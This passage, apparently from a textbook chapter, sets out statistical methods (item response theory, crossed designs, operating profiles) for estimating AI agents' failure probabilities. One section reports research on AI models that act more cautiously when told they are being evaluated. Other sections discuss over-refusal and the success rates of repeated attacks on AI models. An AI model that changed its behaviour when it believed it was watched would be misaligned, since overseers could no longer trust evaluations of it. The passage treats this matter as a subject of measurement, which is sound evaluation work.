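| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | -0.21 |
| HarmBench | refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | -0.90 |
| XSTest | refusal and over-refusal | 0.46 | -0.53 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.85 | -0.06 |
| WMDP | lack of dangerous knowledge | -0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus sign for HarmBench in the safety column presumably means the fitted dimension runs from safe to unsafe. The direction of such a dimension is arbitrary, so only the size of the correlation matters.

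BBQ and WMDP show that a benchmark's label can mislead. BBQ's questions invite a stereotyped answer, but an AI model also has to follow who did what in each story, and BBQ scores track reasoning much more closely than safety. An analyst who used BBQ failures to estimate the probability of biased behaviour could therefore be measuring poor reading instead. On WMDP, a lack of dangerous knowledge counts as success, so stronger AI models score worse.

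The two-dimensional model was 79% accurate at predicting whether an AI model would get an unseen question right, compared with 70% for a guess based on the AI model's average score on the benchmark. But the average score was slightly better for ranking AI models by their results on unseen questions. A richer model is therefore more useful to a risk analyst, who needs the chance of failure on a particular kind of task, than to someone compiling a leaderboard.

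Ai2 found one safety dimension, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two or three. The results are compatible because Ai2's suite has no test of truthfulness, and adding six reasoning benchmarks makes the split between reasoning and safety the most prominent. Ai2 warns that another selection of benchmarks could give other dimensions, and none of the AI models in its study came out after March 2025. The number of dimensions can change with the tests and AI models, so an analyst has to check it again for the system's operating profile, the mix of tasks and conditions it meets in use.

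### One benchmark, several abilities

A single benchmark can also mix abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 AI models' results on 398 HarmBench items. The items include direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest and compared their predictions of the hidden results.

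The best model with one dimension typically assigned a probability of 72% to what actually happened, and a model with a separate ability for each of the three kinds of item assigned 77%. These probabilities are converted from the log-loss of the predictions. Dividing the items into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment, gave almost the same result as dividing them by kind.

The two-parameter model with one dimension did far worse, at 63%. This should not count against a single scale, because the simpler Rasch model reached 72% with the same data. The two-parameter model probably overfitted or failed to converge on a good solution.

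Copyright items account for most of the separation. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on embedded requests, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright items. Stewart and colleagues suggest that an AI model's success on copyright items depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. Ai2 also found HarmBench's copyright questions much less related to safety than the rest. Without the copyright items, adding a second dimension raised the typical probability only from 74.6% to 75.7%, so one scale is a fair approximation for HarmBench's other requests.

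Stewart and colleagues then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models to test whether an item is equally hard for AI models of the same ability from different developers. When they matched the AI models on a single overall ability, 13 of the 398 items differed in difficulty between the two developers' models, but only one did when they matched on ability for that kind of item.

The drop from 13 to 1 suggests that most of the apparent developer differences came from combining unlike items. It doesn't prove that, because the separate abilities are estimated from the same items being tested, so they can absorb a real difference between developers. With 32 AI models, the test would also miss small differences.

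### Faulty items

Some results don't fit a shared scale because the benchmark is flawed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for items on which stronger AI models do no better than weaker ones. They correlated the score on each item with the total score on all the others, a simple measure of discrimination. Some items in MMLU, the benchmark that PromptEval used, had correlations near or below zero. A negative correlation means that models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do worse on that item. MMLU-Pro, a revised version with more carefully selected questions, had far fewer items with correlations near or below zero, but still had some.

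When an item has negative discrimination, more able AI models are less likely to succeed on it. If the discrimination is -1 instead of 1, a model with ability 2 succeeds on an item of difficulty 0 only 12% of the time, not 88%. An analyst who assumes that all items have the same positive discrimination would consider this item easy and badly underestimate the chance of failure.

The usual suspect is a wrong answer key, and Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a detector for it from the four-parameter model. They used the results of 114 AI models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, the procedure fits two curves:

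1. On one curve, a sufficiently strong AI model always agrees with the answer key.
2. On the other, a sufficiently strong AI model never agrees with it.

The procedure flags an item if the second curve fits better. Of the 874 items it flagged, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong key. Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for creating labels. Others had passed unnoticed from an older benchmark into a newer one.

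Because there are so many unflagged items, the 3% amounts to roughly 550 items, so the detector may have missed about two in five of the faulty ones. The reference labels also came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong AI models. The detector looks for items where strong AI models disagree with the answer key, so it and the labels could share the same mistakes. If most strong models give the same wrong answer to a question, both might mark a correct key as wrong.

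*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for flagging faulty benchmark questions. Experts reviewed flagged questions from nine benchmarks and found that up to 84% were faulty. But the method assumes that each benchmark measures one ability and flags questions whose results depart from that pattern, so it can also flag a sound question that tests a different ability. If an evaluator deletes every flagged question without reading it, the remaining results will fit one scale better, partly because the deletions removed evidence against a single scale.

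The opposite mistake is to treat every extra dimension as an ability. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The puzzles fell into three clusters, largely according to their correct answers. Some AI models seemed to favour particular animals as answers, such as wolves, regardless of the puzzle. A statistical model with three abilities would fit these results well, but none of the three would be skill at deduction.

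### Conditions that affect AI models differently

Most of these studies compare items and leave the conditions alone. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, varied the conditions on purpose. Three language models marked the same 153 undergraduate psychology essays under 27 prompts, which combined three settings at three levels each:

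- the marking criteria: none, a summary or the full scheme
- calibration: no information about the usual spread of marks, some information, or information plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle
- the scoring strategy: give a mark directly, judge separate aspects first, or choose a grade band first and then weigh the evidence

For each prompt, Corsi and colleagues calculated the typical distance between the AI model's marks and the human marks. They then calculated how much of the variation between prompts came from each setting. The table gives these shares with 95% intervals. A dash marks settings with no statistically significant effect.

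| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking criteria | – | – | 57% (29–78%) |
| Calibration | 24% (3–48%) | – | – |
| Scoring strategy | 32% (6–56%) | 35% (8–60%) | – |

Scoring strategy mattered most for Claude and GPT-5.4, while the marking criteria mattered most for Gemini. The best prompt also differed between the three universities that supplied the essays.

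The intervals are very wide because each column is based on only 27 prompts. Finding a significant effect in one AI model but not in another also doesn't show that the two effects differ, and Corsi and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. The shares don't measure how large the effects are. GPT-5.4 was the least sensitive to prompts overall, so 35% of its variation may be a smaller change than 24% of Claude's. The outcome was marking error, so an analyst who wanted to count failures would have to choose how large an error is unacceptable.

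Other evidence supports this result. In the PromptEval data, templates that helped one AI model didn't reliably help another, and Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can change how AI models rank.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured something close to a condition effect in log-odds when they tested methods for catching AI models that behave differently under evaluation. Their system prompt told the AI model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With this prompt, the estimated ability on HarmBench, where higher means more refusals, rose by a median of 1.69 and a maximum of 3.94. For an item with a discrimination of 1, these shifts multiply the odds of refusal by about 5 and 51. Some of the spread comes from differences between the three prompt wordings they tried rather than between AI models.

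### A single table of condition factors

SPAR-H has one table for all operators, with some separate factors for diagnosis and action. A similar table for AI would need more columns, because the same condition can reduce one kind of failure and increase another.

Suppose an AI model complies with 10% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones. A stricter system prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal on every request. Compliance with harmful requests falls to 3.9%, and refusal of harmless ones rises to 23.2%. The condition factor for the stricter prompt is therefore 0.39 for harmful compliance and 2.3 for refusal of harmless requests.

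A single factor for "failure" can't replace these two, because its value would depend on the mix of requests. If half the requests are harmful, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 13.6%, a factor of 1.36. If 90% are harmful, it falls to 5.9%, a factor of 0.59. An analyst who measured the factor on a safety benchmark of mostly harmful requests would conclude that the stricter prompt makes the system more reliable, but the same prompt would more than double the failure rate of a customer-service agent that almost never receives a harmful request.

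Differences between AI models cause a similar problem even with only one kind of failure. Suppose two AI models fail 2% of the time under nominal conditions, and long context has an effect of 0.3 on the first and 1.7 on the second. A shared table would use the average effect of 1 and predict a failure rate of 5.3% for both, but the true rates are 2.7% and 10.0%. The table would be about right for the average AI model, but a company that deploys the second would see failures almost twice as often as expected.

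Giving every AI model and every kind of failure its own column would solve this in principle. But with eight conditions, three kinds of failure and ten AI models, the table would have 240 entries, and each new AI model would add another 24. A mixed model can reduce the testing needed by using the average effect across AI models as the starting estimate for a new one. The less the effects vary across AI models, the less testing a new one needs. If their standard deviation is 0.2 in log-odds, the average predicts the odds of failure to within a factor of about 1.2 for roughly two-thirds of AI models, and a shared table would be enough for most purposes. If it is 0.7, the error for those two-thirds can be as large as a factor of 2, and it is larger for the rest.

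## What data does it take to estimate the model?

To estimate a condition's effect, an analyst needs results for the same tasks with and without the condition. Estimating task difficulties that hold for more than one AI model also requires results from a varied set of models, and such results are usually scarce.

### The same tasks with and without the condition

Suppose an agent with ability 0 attempts task A many times with short context and task B many times with long context:

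| Task | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| A | fails 12% | no runs |
| B | no runs | fails 50% |

The log-odds of failure are -2 for A and 0 for B. The gap of 2 could come entirely from B being harder, entirely from long context, or half from each, and all three explanations fit the data equally well. More runs would only make the estimates of the 12% and 50% failure rates more precise. Results from other AI models wouldn't help either, because B's difficulty and the long context would still occur together.

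Running both tasks both ways settles the question:

| Task | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| A | fails 12% | fails 27% |
| B | fails 27% | fails 50% |

Long context raises the log-odds of failure by 1 on each task, and B is harder than A by 1. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Difficulty and ability cancel within each task:

(difficulty - ability + condition effect) - (difficulty - ability) = condition effect

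Three of the four cells would be enough to find the two difficulties and the effect, so the fourth can be used to check that the effect is the same on both items. If B failed only 12% of the time with short context, the effect would be 2 on B and 1 on A, and the formula would need a condition-by-item term.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) applies this design to language, using the same questions in several languages. Its Rasch model gives each AI model a separate ability for each language, so a question's difficulty cancels when the analyst compares two languages. The comparison is sound only if translation changes nothing but the language, since a badly translated question is a different item. Agent tasks carry the same risk. If an analyst lengthens the context with old log files and one contains the answer, the task becomes easier for a reason unrelated to length.

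Some benchmarks already supply crossed data. *Data*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, lists BigCodeBench and CyBench. BigCodeBench's programming problems come in two prompt formats, and the same AI model gets different scores on the same problems in the two formats. Agents can attempt CyBench's hacking challenges with or without guidance through subtasks. For other conditions, the analyst has to build the second version of each task, and sometimes that is impossible. Checking a 300-page contract, for example, has no short-context version, so the contract's length is part of the task's difficulty.

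### Linking tasks

Evaluators don't have to run every task under every condition, but the sets of results must overlap. Suppose one team tests older AI models on tasks 1 to 40, and another tests newer models on tasks 31 to 70. Each team fits its own Rasch model, with its own arbitrary zero. The ten shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the first scale and -0.8 on the second, so adding 1 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale puts them on the first scale.

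The shared tasks are linking items, and their estimated difficulties should all shift by about the same amount between the two fits. If nine shift by 1 and the tenth by 3, something about the tenth task has probably changed, such as a website it uses. The link also has error. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.4 in each fit, a link through ten tasks has a standard error of about 0.18. That error affects every comparison between the two sets of AI models, and adding more unshared tasks won't reduce it.

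When conditions are fitted separately, a careless choice of zero can hide a condition's effect on difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits a separate IRT model to each of 11 language versions of a mathematics benchmark and each of 42 combinations of language and subject in another benchmark. If every question were one unit harder in one language than in another, and each fit set the average difficulty to zero, the estimated difficulties would be the same in both languages, and every AI model would seem one unit less able in the harder language. The analyst can recover the effect because the same AI models answered in both languages, but could not if the AI models and the questions both differed.

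In the same study, running about 100 open-weight models on the two benchmarks took roughly 280 hours on an A100 GPU, while all 159 model fits together took less than one hour on an ordinary processor. Because fitting takes so little compute, an analyst can simulate a planned design before running any models and check whether it would recover the effects. PromptEval's balanced sampling of templates and questions is a reasonable way to choose which cells to fill.

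### Testing every combination

Five conditions that are each present or absent make 32 combinations. An analyst who tests every combination directly doesn't have to assume anything about how conditions combine. But supporting a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence for one combination takes 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Testing all 32 would take about 9,600 runs.

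Even a very reliable agent would usually fall short of this standard in at least one combination. With a true failure rate of 0.1% in every combination, it would complete the 300 runs in one combination without a failure 74% of the time, but it would complete all 9,600 runs without a failure only about once in 15,000 attempts. Allowing one failure per combination would require about 475 runs in each, or 15,200 in total.

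A formula with fewer terms needs fewer runs because each run contributes to the estimate for every combination. If the analyst spreads the runs evenly and failure rates don't differ much between combinations, the precision of each prediction depends roughly on the number of runs divided by the number of terms. The table shows how many runs it takes to predict each combination's failure rate about as precisely as 300 direct runs would measure it.

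| Formula | Terms | Runs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and five condition effects | 6 | 1,800 | no interactions |
| The same, plus every pair | 16 | 4,800 | no interactions among three or more conditions |
| A separate rate for each combination | 32 | 9,600 | none |

The smaller amount of data is therefore enough only if the assumption in the last column holds. If three conditions together add an extra 1 to the log-odds, a formula fitted to other combinations will understate the odds of failure under all three by a factor of 2.7.

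The precision of the estimates also depends on which combinations of conditions are tested. Suppose an analyst splits 1,800 runs between the nominal case and each of five conditions alone, with 300 runs each. The analyst would estimate each effect from only 600 runs and couldn't learn how conditions combine. If the 1,800 runs were instead spread evenly over all 32 combinations, the analyst could estimate each effect by comparing 900 runs that have the condition with 900 that don't, which cuts the variance of the estimate to about a third.

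The analyst can also estimate every pairwise interaction from half the combinations. The 16 combinations with one, three or five conditions present are enough to estimate the 16 terms in the table's second row. But they leave no data for checking the assumption and omit the nominal case, so it makes sense to add a few more combinations, starting with those common in the operating profile.

These savings apply only if the agent fails often enough for the runs to show differences in failure rate between combinations. If it completes all 1,800 runs without a failure, there are no such differences from which to estimate effects. The roughly 56 runs of each combination, taken alone, support only the conclusion that its failure rate is below about 5%.

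### Several runs of one task

All of these counts assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs for one combination consist of 30 tasks with ten runs each. Runs of the same task share its quirks, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is ρ, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is roughly

effective runs = 300 / (1 + 9ρ)

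If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs spread evenly over 30 tasks provide about as much information as 55 independent runs. At a correlation of 1, every run of a task has the same result, so the 300 runs count as only 30. If none of them fails, they support a failure rate below 9.5% on new tasks at 95% confidence, whereas 300 independent runs would support a rate below 1%. The GAIA agents in the HiBayES study came close to a correlation of 1.

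A crossed design runs each task under both conditions, so anything that makes a task easier or harder in both versions cancels when the two are compared. This makes condition effects easier to estimate, although these shared features make the overall failure rate harder to estimate. Differences in the condition effect between tasks don't cancel. If the effect of long context has a standard deviation of 0.8 across tasks, the average over 30 tasks has a standard error of at least 0.15, however many times each task is run. With 120 tasks, the minimum is 0.07. When a new task costs about as much as repeating an old one, adding the new task is usually better.

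A task's difficulty term accounts for quirks that affect all AI models equally, but not for one model's trouble with one task. If a model can't read the file format in task 17, it will fail that task under all eight conditions in a test. An analysis that treats the failures as independent counts one weakness eight times. The linked failures violate local independence, and there are several remedies.

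A latent-difficulty model can include a term for each pairing of an AI model and a task. Psychometricians use a similar term for a group of questions about the same reading passage, which they call a testlet. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* uses a Rasch model with testlet effects specific to each AI grader, and tests whether the data are sufficient to estimate it. The test generates artificial results from the fitted model, fits the model again to those results, and compares the recovered abilities and difficulties with the originals. An analyst can use the same procedure for any design. Because the artificial results follow the model by construction, good recovery doesn't mean the model is right.

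The other main remedy is to keep the formula and correct the standard errors. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* groups responses into clusters by AI model when it calculates the uncertainty of item parameters, and by item when it calculates the uncertainty of abilities. This allows any dependence among responses within a cluster but assumes that separate clusters are independent. Closely related AI models or items can violate that assumption.

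The evidence is mixed on whether errors on separate benchmark questions remain linked after the model is fitted. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures this with Q3, the correlation between the remaining errors on two questions. Q3 averages 0.004 for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and 0.002 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 1% of HellaSwag pairs exceed 0.20 after an adjustment. In *AI Cartography*, by contrast, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found linked errors in data from more than 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The links remained under all six arrangements of general and benchmark-specific abilities that they tried.

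The near-zero average is only weakly reassuring, because fitting makes each AI model's errors roughly cancel across items, which keeps the average low even when some pairs are closely linked. The 1% is more informative, since among 1,000 items it would amount to about 5,000 linked pairs, perhaps enough to make every arrangement fail a strict test with thousands of AI models. An agent's runs on one task under several conditions have much more in common than two separate exam questions do, so the low figures from exams shouldn't reassure a risk analyst.

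### Too few test-takers

AI benchmarks tend to have many more questions than test-takers, whereas a school exam might have 50 questions and 10,000 candidates. Stanford AIMS Lab lists response matrices of 48 AI models by 12,257 questions for MMLU-Pro, 14 agents by 812 tasks for the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, and 8 by 40 for CyBench. The matrices may also have systematic gaps. In LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding programming problems, older AI models attempted only 713 or 880 of the 1,055 problems.

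The number of AI models limits how precisely an item's difficulty can be estimated. In the best case, every model has about an even chance on the item and its ability is already known. The standard error of the difficulty is then 0.5 with 16 models, 0.2 with 100 and 0.1 with 400. Estimates are less precise for items that models rarely fail, which are often the ones a risk analyst cares about most. If 16 models each have a 95% chance of success, there is a 44% chance that none of them fails, and no finite difficulty then fits the data. The fitting procedure either keeps lowering the estimate or stops at a value that depends on the prior.

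*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026) is a large simulation study of estimation with too few AI models and too many items. The study also covers how abilities are distributed. Standard tools often assume a normal distribution, but the abilities of AI models may be skewed, clustered or split into several peaks.

They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices under three common item response models. Because they had set the true abilities and difficulties, they could see how far each estimate was off. They compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions:

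- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item parameters that best explain the results, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of abilities and item parameters, so it also measures their uncertainty, but it is slow.
- Variational inference approximates that range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, which is much faster.
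- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator uses a pair of neural networks, one for AI models and one for items, to produce the numbers in the formula.

The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The estimators that scale could give unreliable rankings and item characteristics when the set of AI models was small or its abilities weren't normally distributed. Requiring a minimum number of models is therefore not enough, since a larger set can still produce unreliable estimates if it consists of one weak cluster and one strong one. The study also examined predicted performance, which is closest to what a risk analyst needs. The main failures it reported concern rankings and item characteristics, but a prediction for a particular task relies on that task's estimated difficulty, so errors in difficulty can also make the prediction less accurate.

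Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, encountered both problems. They used mirt, a standard package for maximum-likelihood fitting, to analyze the results of 2,211 language models. It worked on benchmarks with 541 and 756 items but failed to converge on four with between 1,192 and 12,032 items. In their simulations, py-irt, a package for variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the other methods. Qu and colleagues were promoting their own method, which ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the best alternative, but their findings agree with the independent simulation study.

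A further drawback for risk analysis is that the original neural estimator gives only a single best estimate of each ability and item parameter, with no measure of uncertainty, according to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026). The paper adds intervals for these estimates without changing how the networks train.

### How many AI models are enough?

Fits to real results show that the amount of data needed can vary widely. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports trying to fit a two-parameter model to only 15 AI models, and cites 200 test-takers as the classical minimum for such a model. The fit had not converged after two million evaluations of the formula. The estimated abilities ran from -15.9 to 11.1 and the estimated difficulties from -31.9 to 25.2. The paper's simpler one-parameter fit converged without trouble.

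The failed fit still ranked the AI models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.986. But it implausibly implies that, at the average discrimination of 0.67, the strongest model would fail the easiest item about three times in ten trillion attempts. A good ranking is therefore not evidence that a fit can supply failure probabilities.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that 12 well-chosen AI models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. It tests this by refitting with models left out, which is an easy test to pass. Suppose true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a 12-model estimate adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. Estimates from all 12 models and from 11 of them would correlate at about 0.99 because they share nearly all their errors, while estimates from two separate sets of 12 would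 correlate at only 0.86. The leave-out test also covers only the benchmarks without agents.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) randomly splits 1,000 AI model entries into two sets of 500 and estimates the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from each set. The estimates from the two sets correlate at 0.992, so chance error is tiny with 500 entries. However, the 1,000 entries include only 869 distinct models, which come from just 50 combinations of model family and size. A random split puts mostly the same families in both sets, so the high correlation can't show that the difficulty estimates would hold for a new family.

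### Related AI models and scaffolds

Leaderboards contain many modified copies of a few base models, made by retraining a model on extra data, merging two models, or compressing one to run on cheaper hardware. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, and warn that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the fitted structure toward the dominant model families. If 1,000 AI models form 50 groups of 20 and results correlate at 0.8 within a group, they provide about as much information as 62 unrelated models.

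An analyst can keep one model per family, give each family its own term, or resample whole families when calculating uncertainty. Running one model repeatedly doesn't add test-takers. As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out, repeated queries can reduce the noise in that model's results but can't show how hard the items are for other models.

For agents, the test-taker is the language model together with its scaffold. Ten language models in three scaffolds fill 30 rows of the response matrix, but they are far from 30 independent test-takers. Running every model in every scaffold does let the analyst separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. If each developer tests only its own model in its own scaffold, the two contributions are confounded, as difficulty and context were in the first grid.

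An analyst who studies one deployed agent can avoid much of the shortage. Repeated runs on a task measure the agent's log-odds of failure, which already combine its ability with the task's difficulty. Running the agent on each task under each condition then gives its condition effects without data from other AI models. The analyst does need other models' results to estimate the difficulty of tasks the agent hasn't attempted, or to apply the effects to its successor.

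### Answer probabilities and pass rates

A right-or-wrong score treats two AI models the same when both choose the correct option, even if one gave it a probability of 40% and the other 95%. When a developer exposes these probabilities, or when an agent repeats a task often enough to have a pass rate, the analyst can fit the item response model directly to the probabilities or pass rates.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use a model called Beta-IRT. The item response formula gives the expected fraction, and the observed fraction varies around it according to a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Another parameter sets how closely the observations cluster around the expected value. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) instead uses a normal distribution whose variance is largest at an expected score of 0.5 and shrinks toward 0 and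 1. Both approaches account for scores having less room to vary near the ends of the range.

In simulations by Truong and colleagues with 100 questions, Beta-IRT recovered the item parameters from as few as two test-takers, while right-or-wrong scores required 30 to 60 times as many. The simulated probabilities had almost no noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Token probabilities may be that stable, but estimating a pass rate near 50% with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 runs per question for each test-taker. Two test-takers on 100 questions would therefore need 500,000 runs, compared with 12,000 for 120 test-takers with right-or-wrong scores.

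The simulation also assumes that every AI model finds the same questions hard. If that were true and the probabilities were exact, one AI model would be enough for a Rasch fit, because its log-odds would give every question's difficulty up to a constant. But real AI models differ in which questions they find hard. If a question's difficulty varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.8, estimating its average difficulty from two models leaves a standard error of 0.57, however precise their probabilities are. Beta-IRT can make better use of each AI model, but it still needs a varied set of them.

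Agents often have pass rates of exactly 0 or 1, where the logarithm of the beta density can become infinite. The analyst has to move these values slightly inward or use a beta-binomial model, which works with the counts. The fractional-response method in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* can use 0 and 1 unchanged. It requires only that the formula gives the right average, and it can combine data from language models that report probabilities with data from those that have only binary (right-or-wrong) scores. In the paper's simulations, adding test-takers with probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding test-takers with binary scores. Adding noisy binary scores to an already precise set could make the estimates worse, because the method gave every observation equal weight.

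The method assumes that answer probabilities and binary scores measure the same tendency. But the probability a model gives the letter "B" straight after a question may differ from its chance of choosing B after several pages of reasoning. When the paper combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with binary scores, estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two evaluation protocols. An analyst who combined such data without including a term for the protocol could mistake that shift for a difference between AI models.

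It is also informative to know which wrong answer an AI model chose. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) fits a statistical model of how AI models distribute their answers across all the options of a multiple-choice question. This approach predicted held-out results better than right-or-wrong models, regardless of how many AI models were used for fitting. The right-or-wrong models also became unstable when fitted to only a few AI models. Agent tasks have no answer options, but an analyst could record how each run failed, for example by running out of time, editing the wrong file or deleting data, and fit those outcomes in the same way. This would also separate harmless failures from harmful ones, though there would be fewer examples of each type.

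## How does a fitted model yield a failure probability for a risk analysis?

A fitted latent-difficulty model gives the probability that one agent fails at one task under stated conditions. A risk analysis usually needs the probability of failure over all the work the agent will do, which the analyst calculates as a weighted average of the single-task probabilities. The result is wrong if the analyst averages too early or treats failures that share a cause as independent.

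### Failure and demand

A failure probability in a risk analysis is a probability per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job. For an agent that handles refund requests, a demand could be one request, and a failure could be a refund that company policy forbids. A test of the agent might also count runs that time out as failures. If only a fifth of the failed runs end in a forbidden refund, the test's failure rate is five times the probability the analysis needs. The analyst should score the runs for forbidden refunds and fit the model to those scores.

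The number of attempts is part of the definition too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, warns that success rates from different studies of attacks on AI models often aren't comparable. Some studies give the attacker a single attempt, while others count an attack as successful if any of hundreds of attempts works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%.

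Scoring errors can also swamp the result when failures are uncommon. Suppose an AI judge catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. If the true failure rate is 1%, the measured rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.9%

A model fitted to the judge's verdicts will reproduce the 5.9%, so the analyst has to estimate the judge's error rates against human labels and correct for them.

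### The operating profile

Suppose the refund agent has ability 2. Half of its requests are routine, with difficulty -4, and half are hard, with difficulty 0. Under nominal conditions, the log-odds of failure are therefore -6 for routine requests and -2 for hard ones. As in the earlier example, long context adds 1 to the log-odds and ambiguous instructions add 0.5.

The company's logs show how often each combination of request and conditions occurs. These shares make up the operating profile, and the table lists them next to the failure probabilities from the formula.

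| Conditions | Routine: share of requests | Routine: failure probability | Hard: share of requests | Hard: failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0.25% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous only | 4% | 0.41% | 5% | 18.2% |
| Long context only | 4% | 0.67% | 5% | 26.9% |
| Both | 2% | 1.10% | 20% | 37.8% |

Multiplying each share by its failure probability and adding the eight products gives a failure rate of 12.4% per request.

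The two conditions often occur together, mostly on hard requests. If the analyst estimated the conditions' effects with the task held fixed, this overlap affects only the shares, so nothing is counted twice. The shares describe conditions that arise in use, so the analyst would need different shares for a condition that the company imposes on requests.

The analyst needs joint counts to calculate the shares. Each condition is present in 31% of requests, and both are present in 22%. An analyst who knew only the 31% figure for each condition, and treated difficulty and the two conditions as independent, would expect both conditions in 9.6% of requests and would get a failure rate of 9.7%.

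Hard requests with both conditions make up a fifth of the work and cause 61% of the failures. If the company could shorten every long context without changing anything else, the failure rate would fall from 12.4% to 7.7%.

Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty, and a table with a row for every combination would soon become too large to manage. An analyst can more easily draw a random sample of, say, 500 logged requests, calculate each one's failure probability under the conditions it arrived with, and average the results. The sample already contains each combination of conditions and difficulty in proportion to how often it occurs.

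### Why averaging comes last

The overall failure rate is the average of the failure probabilities of individual tasks. Calculating one probability from the average difficulty can understate it. For example, ignoring conditions, suppose half the requests have failure log-odds of -6 and half have -2. Their failure probabilities are 0.25% and 11.9%, so the true failure rate is 6.1%. This is more than three times the 1.8% calculated from the average log-odds of -4.

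The conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. Moving from -4 up to -2 adds 10.1 percentage points to the failure probability, while moving from -4 down to -6 removes only 1.6. Easy requests therefore lower the average failure probability by less than equally distant hard requests raise it. With the conditions included, the average log-odds are -3.54, and converting that average would give a failure probability of 2.8% instead of 12.4%.

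To calculate an agent's failure rate, the analyst therefore needs to know its ability, the average difficulty of its tasks, and how widely the difficulties vary. Ignoring the variation makes the failure rate look too low for an agent that usually succeeds and too high for one that usually fails.

### Retries and redundant checks

The same variation in difficulty makes second attempts less valuable. Suppose a check detects every failure under nominal conditions and the agent then tries again. If the two attempts were independent outright, both would fail on 0.061 × 0.061 = 0.37% of requests. If they are independent only once difficulty is given, the analyst has to square the probability for each kind of request before averaging:

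0.5 × 0.0025² + 0.5 × 0.119² = 0.71%

About 98% of the requests that fail once are hard, so a second attempt at them fails 11.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% for first attempts. A retry is still worthwhile because it removes 88% of the failures, but it would remove 94% if the attempts were independent. The gap widens with more attempts, and three in a row fail on 0.085% of requests, nearly four times the 0.023% expected under independence.

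Even 0.71% may be too low, because an agent can have its own persistent trouble with a particular task, as the GAIA agents did. If the refund agent's success probabilities varied as widely around the formula's predictions as in the earlier beta-binomial example, both attempts would fail on 3.4% of requests. A retry would then remove less than half of the failures.

A second agent can help more than a retry if different tasks are hard for it. Suppose both agents have the same overall failure rate. They both fail on 0.71% of requests if the same requests are hard for both, 0.37% if their difficulties are unrelated, and 0.03% if the requests that are hard for one are easy for the other. On capability benchmarks, tasks that are hard for one AI model are mostly hard for the others, so the analyst should assume a figure close to 0.71% until tests show otherwise. A simple rule, such as a cap on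 the size of a refund, could be a better second check than another language model because it won't necessarily fail on the same requests.

Voting among several runs also makes errors on yes-or-no decisions more likely for requests the agent gets wrong more than half the time, although it helps on easier ones. If the agent is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is wrong 65% of the time.

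Attackers who try repeatedly also gain less when difficulty varies across prompts. In the example with 392 attempts, every prompt had a 1% chance of success. If instead 5% of prompts had a 20% chance and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but 392 attempts would succeed on only 5% of prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests reporting how success probabilities are distributed over prompts, because that distribution determines the result for any number of independent attempts.

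### Tasks that no agent has attempted

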